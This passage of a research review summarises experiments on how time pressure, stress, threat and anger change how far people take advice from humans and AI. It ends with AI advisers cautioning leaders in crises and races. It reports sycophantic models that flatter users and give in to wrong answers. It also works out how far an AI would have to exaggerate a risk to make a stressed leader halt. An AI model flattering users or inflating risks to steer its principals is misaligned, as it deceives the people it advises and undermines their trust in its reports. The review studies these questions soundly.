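Rosbach and colleagues counted harmful changes by checking whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test. In about 7% of cases, experts who had been right alone switched to the wrong side after seeing wrong advice. The countdown did not change this rate. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including many in which the expert received no wrong advice, so the rate of overreliance as *Adjust for Trust* defines it must be higher. Some experts whose estimates were near the threshold would also have changed sides on a second look without AI, but the study can't show how many because no group repeated the task alone.

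Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these mistakes more severe, because the average error in the harmful cases was 8 points larger. But each condition had only 19 such cases, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 21 points. The experiment shows slightly more reliance on the AI under time pressure, but it does not establish that the experts became worse at recognising bad advice. Across both conditions, the AI's influence was 0.74 when its estimate was better than the expert's and 0.30 when it was worse. If the countdown made experts worse at telling good advice from bad, those two figures would be closer together under time pressure, but Rosbach and colleagues did not report them separately for each condition.

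Experts with more years of practice gave the AI's advice less weight, as did those who were more confident when they worked alone. The finding on confidence fits earlier experiments with human advisers, in which more confident people also gave advice less weight.

### Judging the adviser instead of the advice

In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Van Rossum (2025) tested whether people who cannot check a recommendation use what they know about its source's reliability when time is short. Seventy-four people judged patterns resembling QR codes, with and without time pressure. Some received advice from a human and others from an AI. Advice from either source was right either 60% or 80% of the time.

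Van Rossum analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a gradual collection of evidence that stops when it reaches one of two limits, one for each answer. In the experiment, advice mainly moved the starting point closer to the limit for the advised answer, so people needed less evidence to choose it. They leaned towards the advice before they had looked properly, and this lean was stronger under time pressure.

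With a human adviser, time pressure significantly increased agreement only when the advice was right 80% of the time. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, people with enough time were biased against the advice, and time pressure reduced this bias. Time pressure did not increase people's reliance on the more accurate AI.

People were wrong to lean against the weaker AI. In a choice between two answers, advice that is right 60% of the time should raise the odds of the recommended answer by a factor of 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and advice that is right 80% of the time should raise them by a factor of 4. So in this experiment a deadline seems to have corrected an unreasonable distrust of the AI, and with human advice it made people more responsive to the better adviser. Neither result fits the idea that people in a hurry accept any advice they get. However, the thesis reports a single experiment with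 several interacting conditions, and only about half of the participants received each kind of advice.

Another student project, the Radboud University bachelor's thesis *Preferences for ChatGPT vs. Human Advisers* (Voorter, 2026), found no effect of time pressure. The analysis covered 71 people, nearly all of them young women, who played a game about trusting another player with money. In each round they saw the other player's last three moves and, two seconds later, advice to choose "in" or "out". They believed that the advice came from ChatGPT in some rounds and from another participant in others. They played first without a time limit and then with a timer on the screen.

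Participants followed the advice in roughly 41 or 42% of rounds whatever its supposed source, with or without the timer. If the 2,272 rounds are treated as independent, the margin of error on the timer's effect is about 4 percentage points, which would rule out a large effect under these conditions. But Voorter always put the timed rounds second, so practice or boredom could have hidden an effect. The sample was also smaller than the 104 people required by the thesis's own calculation. The experiment measured only agreement, so it can't show whether people followed better or worse advice when timed.

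### Advice before or after one's own judgment

In the judge-advisor system, people give their own answer before they see any advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) points out that AI tools such as search engines and workplace software may instead show a recommendation before the user has formed a judgment. That study did not vary deadlines, but it found that people who could win money for accuracy were more likely to override the AI.

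A deadline encourages people to do whatever takes the least time, so its effect could depend on whether they see the advice before or after forming their own answer. People who already have an answer can save time by keeping it, so a deadline could make them follow less advice. It could make people who see the advice first follow more of it, because rejecting it means working out an answer themselves.

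Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared the two orders. Participants played doctors who prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and a set of logical rules. The best medicine was the one that treated the most symptoms, and a second-best medicine earned half marks. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, so it would have averaged 0.70 on its own.

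In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half of them saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. People who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation then had a recommended 20 seconds to reconsider. There was no penalty for taking longer, but the numbers turned red and went below zero. Overreliance here means giving the same answer as the AI when its recommendation was wrong or second-best. Each pair of figures gives the result without timers first, then the result with them.

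| When people saw the AI's recommendation | Overreliance | Accuracy | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0.66 and 0.51 | 86 and 44 |
| With the question | 0.41 and 0.59 | 0.77 and 0.74 | 76 and 41 |
| After their own first answer | 0.36 and 0.44 | 0.79 and 0.76 | 79 and 55 |

The timers increased overreliance by 18 points among people who saw the recommendation with the question (p = 0.008). Among those who answered before seeing it, the increase was 8 points and could be due to chance. The difference between these increases is uncertain, but with the timers running, people who saw the recommendation with the question overrelied on it significantly more than those who answered first.

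Overreliance rose much more than accuracy fell. People without an AI lost 15 points of accuracy under the timers, while those with one lost about 3. The AI therefore improved accuracy by roughly twice as much under time pressure, as expected if a deadline mainly impairs people's own judgment. However, each group without an AI had only about 20 people, and the 95% interval for their loss runs from about 2 to 28 points. In an earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, timers made almost no difference to accuracy without an AI (0.58 and 0.59).

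Swaroop and colleagues did not measure how often people followed the best recommendations. If this increased along with overreliance, people may have been relying more on the AI while telling good recommendations from bad as well as before. The small loss of accuracy is compatible with this, but it is also possible that people became somewhat worse at telling them apart.

Seeing the recommendation first also let people treat more aliens. At the average speeds in the table, someone under time pressure who saw the recommendation first would treat about 29 in 20 minutes and score around 22 points, while someone who answered first would treat about 22 and score around 17. A clinic with a long queue might accept more overreliance in order to treat more patients, but someone making a single important decision would not benefit from treating more cases.

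The averages also hide large differences between people. Those who overrelied in the first half of the session tended to do so in the second. Swaroop and colleagues tested a further group who saw recommendations in varying order. On hard puzzles under time pressure, the heaviest overreliers in this group scored 55% when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer first. People who overrelied less did about equally well either way. This comparison was exploratory and needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

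In the earlier experiment, each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on recommendations shown first rose only from 0.51 without timers to 0.56 with them, which could be due to chance. People who had worked with timers kept working quickly once the timers were gone, so the blocks without timers were not a fair comparison. The experiments with the pathologists, the QR-like patterns and the trust game also tested the same people with and without time pressure, and may have underestimated its effect for the same reason.

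In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separately varied how long participants had to give an initial answer and how long they had to reconsider it after seeing an AI's suggestion. Participants were less likely to follow the suggestion when they had less time to make the final decision. The effect of having less time for the initial answer depended on the task.

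These results help explain why the timers in Swaroop and colleagues' study had no clear effect on the people who answered first. The timers shortened both stages. Rushing the first answer gives people more reason to use advice, but rushing the second look gives them less opportunity to use it, so the two effects could largely cancel out.

Earlier experiments only partly fit this pattern. Swaroop and colleagues report that Rastogi and colleagues (2022) found people's predictions reflected more of their own knowledge when they had more time with an AI's recommendation. This is expected when advice comes first, because the extra time lets people move away from it. Rosbach and colleagues cite two other studies with conflicting results, in which people depended on automated aids more under time pressure (Rice and colleagues, 2008) or less (Rieger and Manzey, 2022). The order of advice may explain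 some of this disagreement, but the tasks also differed.

### Longer decisions with a chatbot

Many important decisions take minutes or hours and have no single right answer. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) studied such a decision in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, with 393 American adults. Participants imagined sitting on the council of a city whose water supply a company had contaminated. The company offered to deal with the contamination if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants decided whether to accept and wrote an essay explaining why, using seven documents that varied in relevance and reliability.

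Participants had either 10 minutes, which people in pilot studies found too short, or 30 minutes, which was ample. Three groups could use a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that had access to all the documents. One group had it for the first third of the time, one for the last third and one throughout. A fourth group never had it. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and evaluating sources.

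| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes | Gain from extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 0.71 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 1.22 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.91 |
| None | 2.75 | 5.76 | 3.01 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did best, but with 30 minutes, those who started without it had the highest average scores. This reversal was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but most of the differences between individual groups were not. With 10 minutes, early and continuous access were each significantly better than late access, but not significantly better than having no chatbot. With 30 minutes, no two groups' essay scores differed significantly. The experiment gives good evidence that a chatbot's effect depends on the time available, and weaker evidence that early access does harm when people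 have plenty of time.

The group with late access and a 10-minute limit shows that advice can take too long to use. They had the chatbot for just over three minutes at the end, and 38% described being unable to use it effectively. They added an average of 0.68 arguments to their essays in that time. They scored lower than people with no chatbot, perhaps because opening a conversation took time away from writing, though the difference could be due to chance.

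When people had 30 minutes, late access to the chatbot seems to have helped them consider the other side. Their essays were less one-sided than those of people with no chatbot and contained about as many arguments. Eight of the 48 people in this group had written only arguments against the company's offer before the chatbot became available. These eight then added an average of about two arguments in favour that had also appeared in the chatbot's replies. So people who had already reached a view took in opposing points only when they had time to rewrite.

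Even with extra time, people with continuous access to the chatbot checked the sources less well than those working alone. With 30 minutes, they correctly judged the trustworthiness of 34% of the documents, compared with 44% for people without the chatbot. They also remembered less of the documents' content. A longer deadline therefore does not guarantee that people will use the time to check advice.

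Zhi and colleagues found no case in their own testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document. Their experiment therefore measures how people use generally sound help and cannot show whether a deadline makes them accept a chatbot's mistakes.

Deadlines can also limit an AI adviser. *Late but Valuable* (2026) compared two versions of a language model, one that answered quickly and one that reasoned first, under deadlines from 2.1 to 60 seconds. A small amount of reasoning improved the decisions the model returned, but the study detected no further improvement from more reasoning. The practical advantage of reasoning grew as the deadline lengthened. When preparation time also counted towards the deadline, both versions did little better than a fallback option under the 2.1-second limit. Tests on a second model, Sonnet 5.5, detected neither the improvement nor the effect of the deadline.

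When a person decides with an AI's advice, some of the time before the deadline has to go to reading that advice. If a decision is due in 60 seconds and the AI reasons for 40 of them, the person has 20 seconds left to understand the recommendation and look for mistakes. A faster answer might be less accurate but leave enough time to catch its errors. Which is better depends on how much the longer reasoning improves the AI's answer and how much the extra reading time would improve the person's decision.

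## When the advice is a warning

Most of the experiments so far used neutral advice, a second opinion on something the decision-maker had no stake in, such as a flight distance or a stranger's weight. A warning opposes something the decision-maker plans to do, so it is usually far from their view. It is also bad news, because it implies the plan is more dangerous or less likely to work than they believed. And it can itself provoke emotion, such as anger at the adviser or worry about the outcome.

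A decision to go ahead is also usually all or nothing. Suppose a surgeon thinks an operation has a 90% chance of success and would cancel it if the chance were below 70%. A colleague puts the chance at 40%. If the surgeon gives that estimate a weight of 0.3, their estimate falls to 75% and the operation goes ahead. The surgeon would cancel only if the weight were above 0.4. Someone who looked only at whether the operation went ahead would conclude that the warning had no effect, although it moved the surgeon's estimate three quarters of the way to the 70% threshold.

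### Advice far from one's own view

Earlier research suggested that people give advice less weight the further it is from their first estimate. Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, tested this in six experiments with 344 participants in total. In the first, 27 students estimated flight distances between European capitals. They believed their adviser had ranked 7th for accuracy among 100 earlier participants, but a computer produced the advice by raising or lowering each student's estimate by between 5% and 75%.

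The students ignored the closest advice about 80% of the time, presumably because it made no practical difference. As the distance between the advice and their first estimate grew, the weight they gave the advice rose steeply and then slowly declined, but their estimates kept moving further. For example, if the weight falls from 0.4 to 0.3 while the distance doubles from 50 to 100 kilometres, the estimate moves 30 kilometres instead of 20. Even in the third experiment, where some of the advice was 150% above the first estimate, the movement showed no sign of shrinking.

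These experiments suggest that a dire warning moves people more than a mild one. This counts against social judgment theory, in which moderately different messages persuade people most and extreme ones less. If the surgeon gave the advice a weight of 0.3, a colleague who put the chance of success at 20% instead of 40% would lower the surgeon's estimate to 69% and stop the operation. An adviser could therefore gain influence by exaggerating, at least until the decision-maker noticed.

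People were more likely to reject distant advice outright when the adviser had a worse reputation. In the third experiment, once the advice was moderately distant, participants ignored it about 20% of the time if the adviser had ranked 7th and nearly twice as often if the adviser had ranked 78th.

Close advice also made participants more confident in their answer, even when they didn't change it. In the first experiment this gain disappeared once the advice was about 35 to 40% away from their answer, but on average the students were no less confident than before they saw it. A decision-maker who hears a distant warning may therefore feel as sure as before.

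Schultze and colleagues did not study warnings, however. Their participants had no plan to defend, and a longer flight distance is neither good nor bad news.

### Bad news after a stressful event

Popovic, Bentele and colleagues (2020) tested how stress changes people's response to information about a danger in *Acute Stress Reduces the Social Amplification of Risk Perception*. They recruited 146 people at the University of Konstanz and analysed data from 141. Of these, 73 took a group version of the Trier Social Stress Test. The other 68 wrote notes about a job they would like and counted silently, with no one judging them.

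Everyone then read six articles about triclosan, an antibacterial chemical in everyday products that hardly any of them had heard of. The articles, which came from a web search, were negative overall and included pages by Greenpeace, the German Environment Agency and a cosmetics trade association. Participants rated their concern about triclosan from 0 to 100 before and after reading, and wrote a message about it for another person.

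| Measure | Control group | Stress group |
|---|---|---|
| Concern before reading | 26.41 | 32.62 |
| Rise in concern | 23.35 | 11.34 |
| Concern after reading | 49.76 | 43.96 |
| Influence factor | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| Negative statements in the message | 43% | 37% |

Concern rose half as much in the stress group. The 95% interval for the 12-point gap, calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, runs from about 5 to 19 points. The influence factor, α, comes from this formula:

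C − C₀ = α(s − C₀)

C₀ is the person's concern before reading and C is their concern afterwards, both divided by 100. The signal, s, is the proportion of the positive and negative statements in the articles that were negative, which was 0.81. For the control group, α is 0.2335/(0.81 − 0.2641), or 0.43. For the stress group, it is 0.1134/(0.81 − 0.3262), or 0.23.

This is the weight of advice formula with s in place of the adviser's estimate. The two are not quite equivalent, because articles whose judgments are 81% negative do not recommend a concern of 81 out of 100. The formula still helps account for the stress group's higher initial concern, which left less room for a rise. With the control group's factor of 0.43, the stress group's concern would have risen by about 21 points, so its higher starting point explains less than 3 points of the gap.

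The more a participant's cortisol rose, the less their concern rose in response to the articles (a correlation of −0.30). In a mediation analysis, the rise in cortisol accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. It did not explain why the stress group's messages were less negative.

Participants who felt more stressed when they gave a rating also reported more concern, both before reading the articles (a correlation of 0.19) and after (0.28). But changes in how stressed they felt were unrelated to changes in their concern, so feeling stressed did not make people more or less responsive to the articles. The feeling faded soon after the speech, while cortisol stayed high throughout the reading.

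Popovic and colleagues describe their analysis of changes in concern as exploratory because they had little earlier research on which to base a prediction. They suggest that people may play down bad news after a threat to calm themselves. But none of the participants were given reassuring articles, so the stressed participants may simply have learned less from anything they read. If so, stress would make people slower to accept good news as well as warnings.

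### Bad news before an expected threat

An earlier study, *Updating Beliefs under Perceived Threat* (Garrett, González-Garzón et al., 2018), seems to show the reverse. It tested whether a threat removes people's usual bias toward learning more from good news about their future than from bad news.

In the laboratory experiment, the researchers told 19 people that at the end of the session they would give a speech on a surprise topic, in front of judges and on video. Through a window, the participants could see the room set up for the panel. They also had 30 seconds to try six difficult math problems. The 16 people in the control group expected to write a short essay that no one would judge, and their math problems were easy.

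All participants then estimated their chances of experiencing 40 misfortunes, such as burglary or card fraud. After each estimate they saw how often the event happens to similar people. This was good news if the figure was lower than their estimate and bad news if it was higher. Later they estimated their chances again.

The control group responded more to good news than to bad, but the threatened group responded about equally to both. The groups differed in their response to bad news (p = 0.02) but not to good news. The threatened group remembered the figures no better than the control group, so better memory does not explain the result. People whose anxiety and skin conductance (a measure of bodily arousal) rose more also responded more to bad news, but cortisol had no detectable relationship with that response. This analysis is fragile because it fitted ten predictors to data from 27 people.

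The second study took place at 17 fire stations in Colorado, where 28 firefighters did the same task online while on duty. The more anxious a firefighter was, the smaller their bias towards good news (correlation −0.51, 95% interval roughly −0.74 to −0.17). More anxious firefighters responded more to bad news, and there was some evidence that they responded less to good news. Nobody manipulated their anxiety, so a tendency to dwell on bad news may have made some of them anxious.

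Globig, Witte and colleagues (2021), in *Under Threat, Weaker Evidence Is Required to Reach Undesirable Conclusions*, used the same threat of a speech with a different task and analysed data from 83 people. Participants watched televisions and telephones pass on a conveyor belt and judged which of the two the factory mainly produced. They earned a bonus if they were in one type of factory and lost money if they were in the other, whatever they answered. Correct answers also earned money, so wishful thinking could cost them money.

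The control group correctly identified 80% of the profitable factories but only 72% of the costly ones. The threatened group correctly identified 76% of the profitable factories and 77% of the costly ones. The threat made people more inclined to reach the unwelcome conclusion but no less accurate overall. In the best-fitting model, this shift came from the speed at which unfavourable evidence built up.

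### Why the findings conflict

Garrett's participants learned about their own risks, while Popovic's read about a chemical, so one possible explanation is that people treat news about themselves differently. But the threat still made participants more responsive to bad news in the conveyor-belt game, which did not concern anyone's character or future.

Another experiment counts against this explanation. In *Self-beneficial belief updating as a coping mechanism for stress-induced negative affect*, Czekalla, Stierand and colleagues (2021) gave 89 people invented feedback on how well they could estimate quantities such as the heights of buildings. Some had just given a stressful speech, some had held a hand in ice water and some had read a text aloud. The ice-water and reading groups learned more from bad feedback than from good, but the speech group did not. The feedback was about the participants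 themselves, yet the stress of the speech shifted their learning towards the good news.

Timing fits the results better.

| Study | When people received the news | Subject of the news | Effect of stress or threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garrett and colleagues, laboratory | Before an expected speech | Their own risk of misfortune | More responsive to bad news |
| Globig and colleagues | Before an expected speech | Whether they were in a costly factory | Less evidence needed for the bad conclusion |
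| Popovic and colleagues | After a speech | A chemical in everyday products | Less influenced by mostly bad news |
| Czekalla and colleagues | After a speech | Their own ability | No longer learned more from bad feedback |

Czekalla and colleagues link this pattern to the body's fast and slow responses to stress. In their account, fast arousal prepares people to notice danger while a threat lies ahead. Once the threat has passed, cortisol is high and people recover, partly by attending to good news. In their data, a larger rise in cortisol was associated with more favourable learning. But the ice water did not change how people learned, even though the rise in cortisol it caused was not significantly different from the rise after the speech, so cortisol alone is not enough to explain the pattern.

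In Cingl's experiment, the task with the bags of marbles also came after the stressful event, and stress did not change how people responded to others' choices. Those choices were neither good nor bad news. Stress that has passed could affect only how people respond to bad news, but the triclosan result could also be due to chance. None of these experiments gave people the same news at both times, so the explanation based on timing relies on comparing studies that also differ in other ways.

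The studies also differ in that Popovic and colleagues measured how far concern moved, while Garrett and colleagues measured the correlation between how surprising each figure was and how much the person's estimate changed. The correlation is 1 both for someone who always moves a tenth of the way towards the figure and for someone who always adopts it completely. A higher correlation therefore means that people's changes matched the size of the surprise more closely, but not necessarily that they moved further. Threat could make people respond more consistently to bad news without giving it more weight.

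Researchers also dispute whether this task measures a response to good and bad news. Burton and colleagues reported the same asymmetry for neutral events, where there should be none. Garrett and Sharot (2023) replied that the critics' data and analysis do not support that claim, and found no asymmetry for neutral events in a new experiment. They developed the research being criticized, so an independent test would be more convincing.

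Studies of the COVID-19 pandemic, a real and lasting threat, only partly agree with the laboratory results. In *Large environmental changes reduce valence-dependent belief updating*, 388 people in quarantine responded equally to good and bad news, as the threatened group had in the laboratory. Unlike the firefighters' response, theirs was unrelated to how anxious they felt. *Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating* compared 65 people tested during the pandemic with 58 tested outside it. The usual optimistic bias faded during the pandemic because people responded less to good news, which made them harder to reassure but not necessarily easier to warn.

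### Warnings at work

Some doctors receive warnings many times a day from hospital software, which interrupts them when a prescription may be dangerous, for example because the patient has an allergy. In a review of such systems, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014), Nanji and colleagues examined 157,483 alerts and found that clinicians overrode 53% of them. The researchers reviewed a sample of these overrides and judged only about half to be appropriate.

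False alarms explain much of why doctors override prescription alerts. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. It then gives 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones. Only about 16% of the alerts are correct, so a doctor who overrides all of them will usually be right.

That does not make overriding them all a good policy, because the two possible mistakes have different costs. Let p be the chance that a warning is correct, H the harm from ignoring a correct one and K the cost of obeying a false one. Obeying is better when

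p × H > (1 − p) × K

Obeying these alerts is worthwhile when ignoring a correct one does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as obeying a false one. A needless check of the patient's notes takes a minute and a severe allergic reaction can kill, so many alerts deserve attention even though most are wrong. The same rule can justify stopping when the weighted average of two estimates would suggest going ahead.

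The evidence suggests that doctors dismiss alerts more because of repetition than because of workload. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017), Ancker and colleagues analysed the records of 112 primary-care clinicians. With each extra reminder during a patient's visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when a larger share of the reminders were repeats. The researchers found no evidence that workload in itself made a difference. A doctor who has already considered a warning for the same patient learns little from seeing it again, so some of these refusals were probably sensible.

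Airline rules usually require pilots to break off a landing and try again if the aircraft is too fast, too high or badly lined up during its final approach. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) reports that pilots do so in only about 3% of such approaches. Safety researchers use the term "plan continuation" for carrying on with a plan despite signs that it is no longer safe.

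In *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft in the Terminal Area*, Rhoda and Pawlak (1999) studied 1,952 encounters between airliners and storms near Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Pilots flew through the storm in 1,310 encounters (about two thirds). They were more likely to fly through when they were close to the airport, running late, flying after dark or following another aircraft. Lateness is a form of time pressure, and the aircraft ahead gives pilots evidence that the route is passable. But the researchers only observed these flights, so they couldn't show what caused the decisions.

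Most aircraft that continue still land safely. Each safe landing makes the rule look like another false alarm, although the danger may have been real but unlikely. Pilots and doctors therefore learn from experience to discount warnings about rare disasters, even when obeying them is the better choice under the formula above.

### When an AI disagrees

Users may also dislike an AI system for warning them. Researchers have studied this by comparing sycophantic AI systems, which flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong, with systems that challenge them.

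Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of OpenAI's model GPT-5.4-mini. The "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy above agreement and to disagree respectfully when it had reason to. Two others were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and the default had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

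In one study, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. In another, 198 people used one of them to get feedback on their own emails. The objective version was the best at resisting pressure to give wrong answers, but participants rated it less respectful and less satisfying than each of the others. They also rated it less trustworthy than the default, which often gave in to that pressure.

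The versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions. However, people who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their views than those who talked to the default. That may be enough to make someone check a plan before acting on it, though the study did not test this. In the email task, the final drafts were about equally good whichever version gave the feedback, so disliking the objective version did not noticeably stop people from using its help.

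*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence (2025)* reports that people rated a sycophantic AI's responses 9% higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more willing to use it again.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 participants discuss personal problems briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, none of them labelled, and then pick the one they would most like to keep talking to. Just over half (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice, so some users evidently see value in being challenged.

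The same researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three AI systems or to none for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic AI found their conversations more helpful than the other users did and reported stronger intentions to act on the advice. They were also more certain of their own views than people with the challenging AI. Their willingness to act is partly unsurprising, since advice that endorses what a person already thinks is easy to follow.

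These preferences resemble the effect of anger at an adviser, which seems to reduce the use of advice more reliably than anger about something else. People who find an AI disrespectful may discount its next warning. But the experiments did not measure anger, and their participants were discussing everyday matters with no deadline or danger. The challenging AI also questioned users' views whether or not they were mistaken. People who avoided it may have been tired of needless objections, as doctors tire of false alarms, and might have reacted differently to an AI that objected only with good reason.

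## Leaders in crises and races who are cautioned by an AI

Suppose a chief executive tells an AI system to start training a more powerful model, or a defence minister tells one to prepare a strike. If the AI simply obeys, a bad order will lead to a bad result. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* (2025) argues that AI systems already do harm this way, by optimising exactly as instructed. If the AI instead refuses orders it considers harmful, its judgment may be wrong and nobody may be able to overrule it. A middle course is for the AI to advise against such an order first, then obey if the person who gave it still wants to go ahead.

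That arrangement prevents harm only if principals sometimes change their minds. The most dangerous orders are likely to come from leaders who face an attack or fear that a rival will overtake them. The experiments described so far tested students, online workers and members of a few professions, but no heads of government or large companies.

### The case for AI advisers

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), an exploratory note from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively proposes draft text for the documents in which AI companies set out how their models should act. Under this text, the AI advises and the user decides. The AI should be more willing to disagree when the stakes are high, and should give its view and a reason without lecturing. If the user still wants help, the AI should provide it, unless that would break its rules against doing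 harm. The AI can therefore refuse some orders, but it can only advise against those that are dangerous without clearly breaking a rule.

Forethought cares about this because AI may speed up events until people need its help to understand them. Leaders who rely on AI may then be more successful and gain influence over everyone else, so the advice they get matters.

In one example, the chief executive of an AI company says that the safety team has found worrying behaviour in the latest model. The team can neither prove nor rule out that the model is systematically deceptive, and recommends a pause. Two competitors are rumoured to be close behind and not pausing. In Forethought's ideal answer, the AI points out that the rumours may be wrong and suggests options between pausing and carrying on, such as contacting the rivals or pausing for 90 days, but doesn't tell the chief executive to stop.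 It also warns that anyone in this position would be inclined to overrate their own company's safety culture and would hate to lose. Forethought judged the answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini "fairly bad" by comparison, because they mostly analysed the strategic situation and rarely questioned how the chief executive was deciding.

In another example, an executive at OpenAI dismisses the AI alignment team's worries and asks an AI to help justify giving the team a minimal share of computing power. The AI disagrees because many experts take the risks seriously, but it still helps write an honest explanation of the low allocation, and its caution changes nothing.

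In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber worries about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems design better AI systems and progress speeds up out of control. He argues that AI advisers would steer the people they advise away from this, if it is dangerous, under three conditions: people trust the advisers, the advisers deserve that trust because they use reliable methods for finding the truth, and different advisers share enough of those methods to trust one another's reasoning. Governments would then know that their rivals were hearing similar advice, which would make it easier to agree on limits.

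Those who build and test AI systems also hope that AI will help people understand their situation and plan ahead. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a core hope for managing AI risks.

All of this depends on what leaders do with the advice, and they may give it the least weight when it matters most. A leader in a crisis has little time to examine an unwelcome recommendation and may be angry with whoever makes it. Goldhaber's reasons for doubt include flattery, biased advice and the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise, but not the strain on leaders. Forethought comes closer, because in its ideal answer the AI asks how the chief executive is feeling and suggests waiting if they are exhausted or rushed.

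An AI following the draft text could still stay silent at the wrong moment. It is instructed not to question how a user has framed a decision if the user would probably find this frustrating, and leaders in a hurry are easily frustrated. It is also given more reason to speak up as the stakes rise, so the two instructions conflict in a crisis.

One reply to the objection is that people facing a threat are often anxious, and anxious people reportedly take more advice. The experiments on bad news also suggest that people heed it more while a threat lies ahead than after it has passed. If that difference is real, a leader who expects an attack may listen to a warning that they would play down an hour after the first missile has landed.

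### How much influence a warning needs

In a hypothetical case, a leader puts the chance that a plan ends in disaster at 2%, an AI puts it at 30%, and the leader would halt the plan if the chance were above 10%. To halt, the leader has to move more than 8 of the 28 percentage points toward the AI's estimate, which is a weight of advice above 8/28, or about 0.286.

The next table uses average weights from earlier experiments. For Popovic and colleagues, it uses the influence factors from their study of stress and bad news.

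| Source of the weight | Weight | Leader's final estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bailey and colleagues, all experiments | 0.39 | 12.9% | Halt |
| Popovic and colleagues, control group | 0.43 | 14.0% | Halt |
| Popovic and colleagues, stress group | 0.23 | 8.4% | Go ahead |
| Gino and colleagues, neutral | 0.36 | 12.1% | Halt |
| Gino and colleagues, anxious | 0.51 | 16.3% | Halt |
| Gino and colleagues, angry | 0.21 | 7.9% | Go ahead |

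A modest difference in weight can therefore reverse the decision, but only when the threshold lies between the two resulting estimates. This means emotion matters most for leaders whose estimates are already close to their threshold. A leader who would halt at 5% would do so in every row of the table, and one who would halt only at 20% would not halt in any of them.

The average weight given to advice also doesn't show how many leaders would stop. An average of 0.43 could mean that every leader moved 43% of the way to the AI's estimate, in which case all of them would halt. It could also mean that 43% of leaders adopted the estimate and the rest ignored it, in which case only 43% would halt. With an average of 0.23, nobody would halt under the first pattern and 23% would under the second. The second pattern may be closer to the truth, because many people either keep their own answer or adopt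 the advice outright.

The calculation assumes that the leader thinks in percentage points. People may instead think about rare events in multiples, so that going from 2% to 4% feels like as big a step as going from 4% to 8%. Odds are a convenient way to represent this. The leader's 2% is odds of 1 to 49, the AI's 30% is 3 to 7, and the threshold of 10% is 1 to 9. The AI's odds are 21 times the leader's, and halting requires the leader's odds to rise by a factor of 5.4. The required weight is then

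log(5.4) / log(21) = 0.56

A leader with a weight of 0.43 ends up at 7.0% on this scale, and one with a weight of 0.23 ends up at about 4%, so both go ahead. An experienced adviser who wants to stop a plan would need to know which way the leader thinks. None of the experiments above measured this for risks this small.

A race can make a leader go ahead despite a warning without changing the weight the leader gives it. Under the previous section's rule for obeying warnings, the right threshold is 10% when ignoring a real danger does nine times as much harm as a needless halt. Suppose a rival would exploit the delay, doubling the harm of a needless halt. The threshold then rises to 2/11, or 18.2%, and the weight required for the leader to halt rises to 0.58. Even the unstressed leader, who puts the chance of danger at 14.0%, now goes ahead, and an observer might blame stress or stubbornness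 for a decision that follows from the competition.

The same rule partly supports Goldhaber's argument. A leader who believes that the rival has had the same warning and will also stop expects to lose less by halting. If the expected loss is half the original, the threshold falls to 5.3% and the required weight to 0.12, so even the stressed leader halts. But the leader has to be confident that the rival will stop, and a leader who distrusts the rival may not believe an AI that says so.

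An AI that honestly estimates the risk at 30% would have to exaggerate it to about 37% to make the stressed leader halt at the original threshold.

### What power does to the weight of advice

Leaders are used to having power, and power may make people surer of themselves. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy*, by Kelly See, Elizabeth Morrison and colleagues (2011), reports four studies that tested this.

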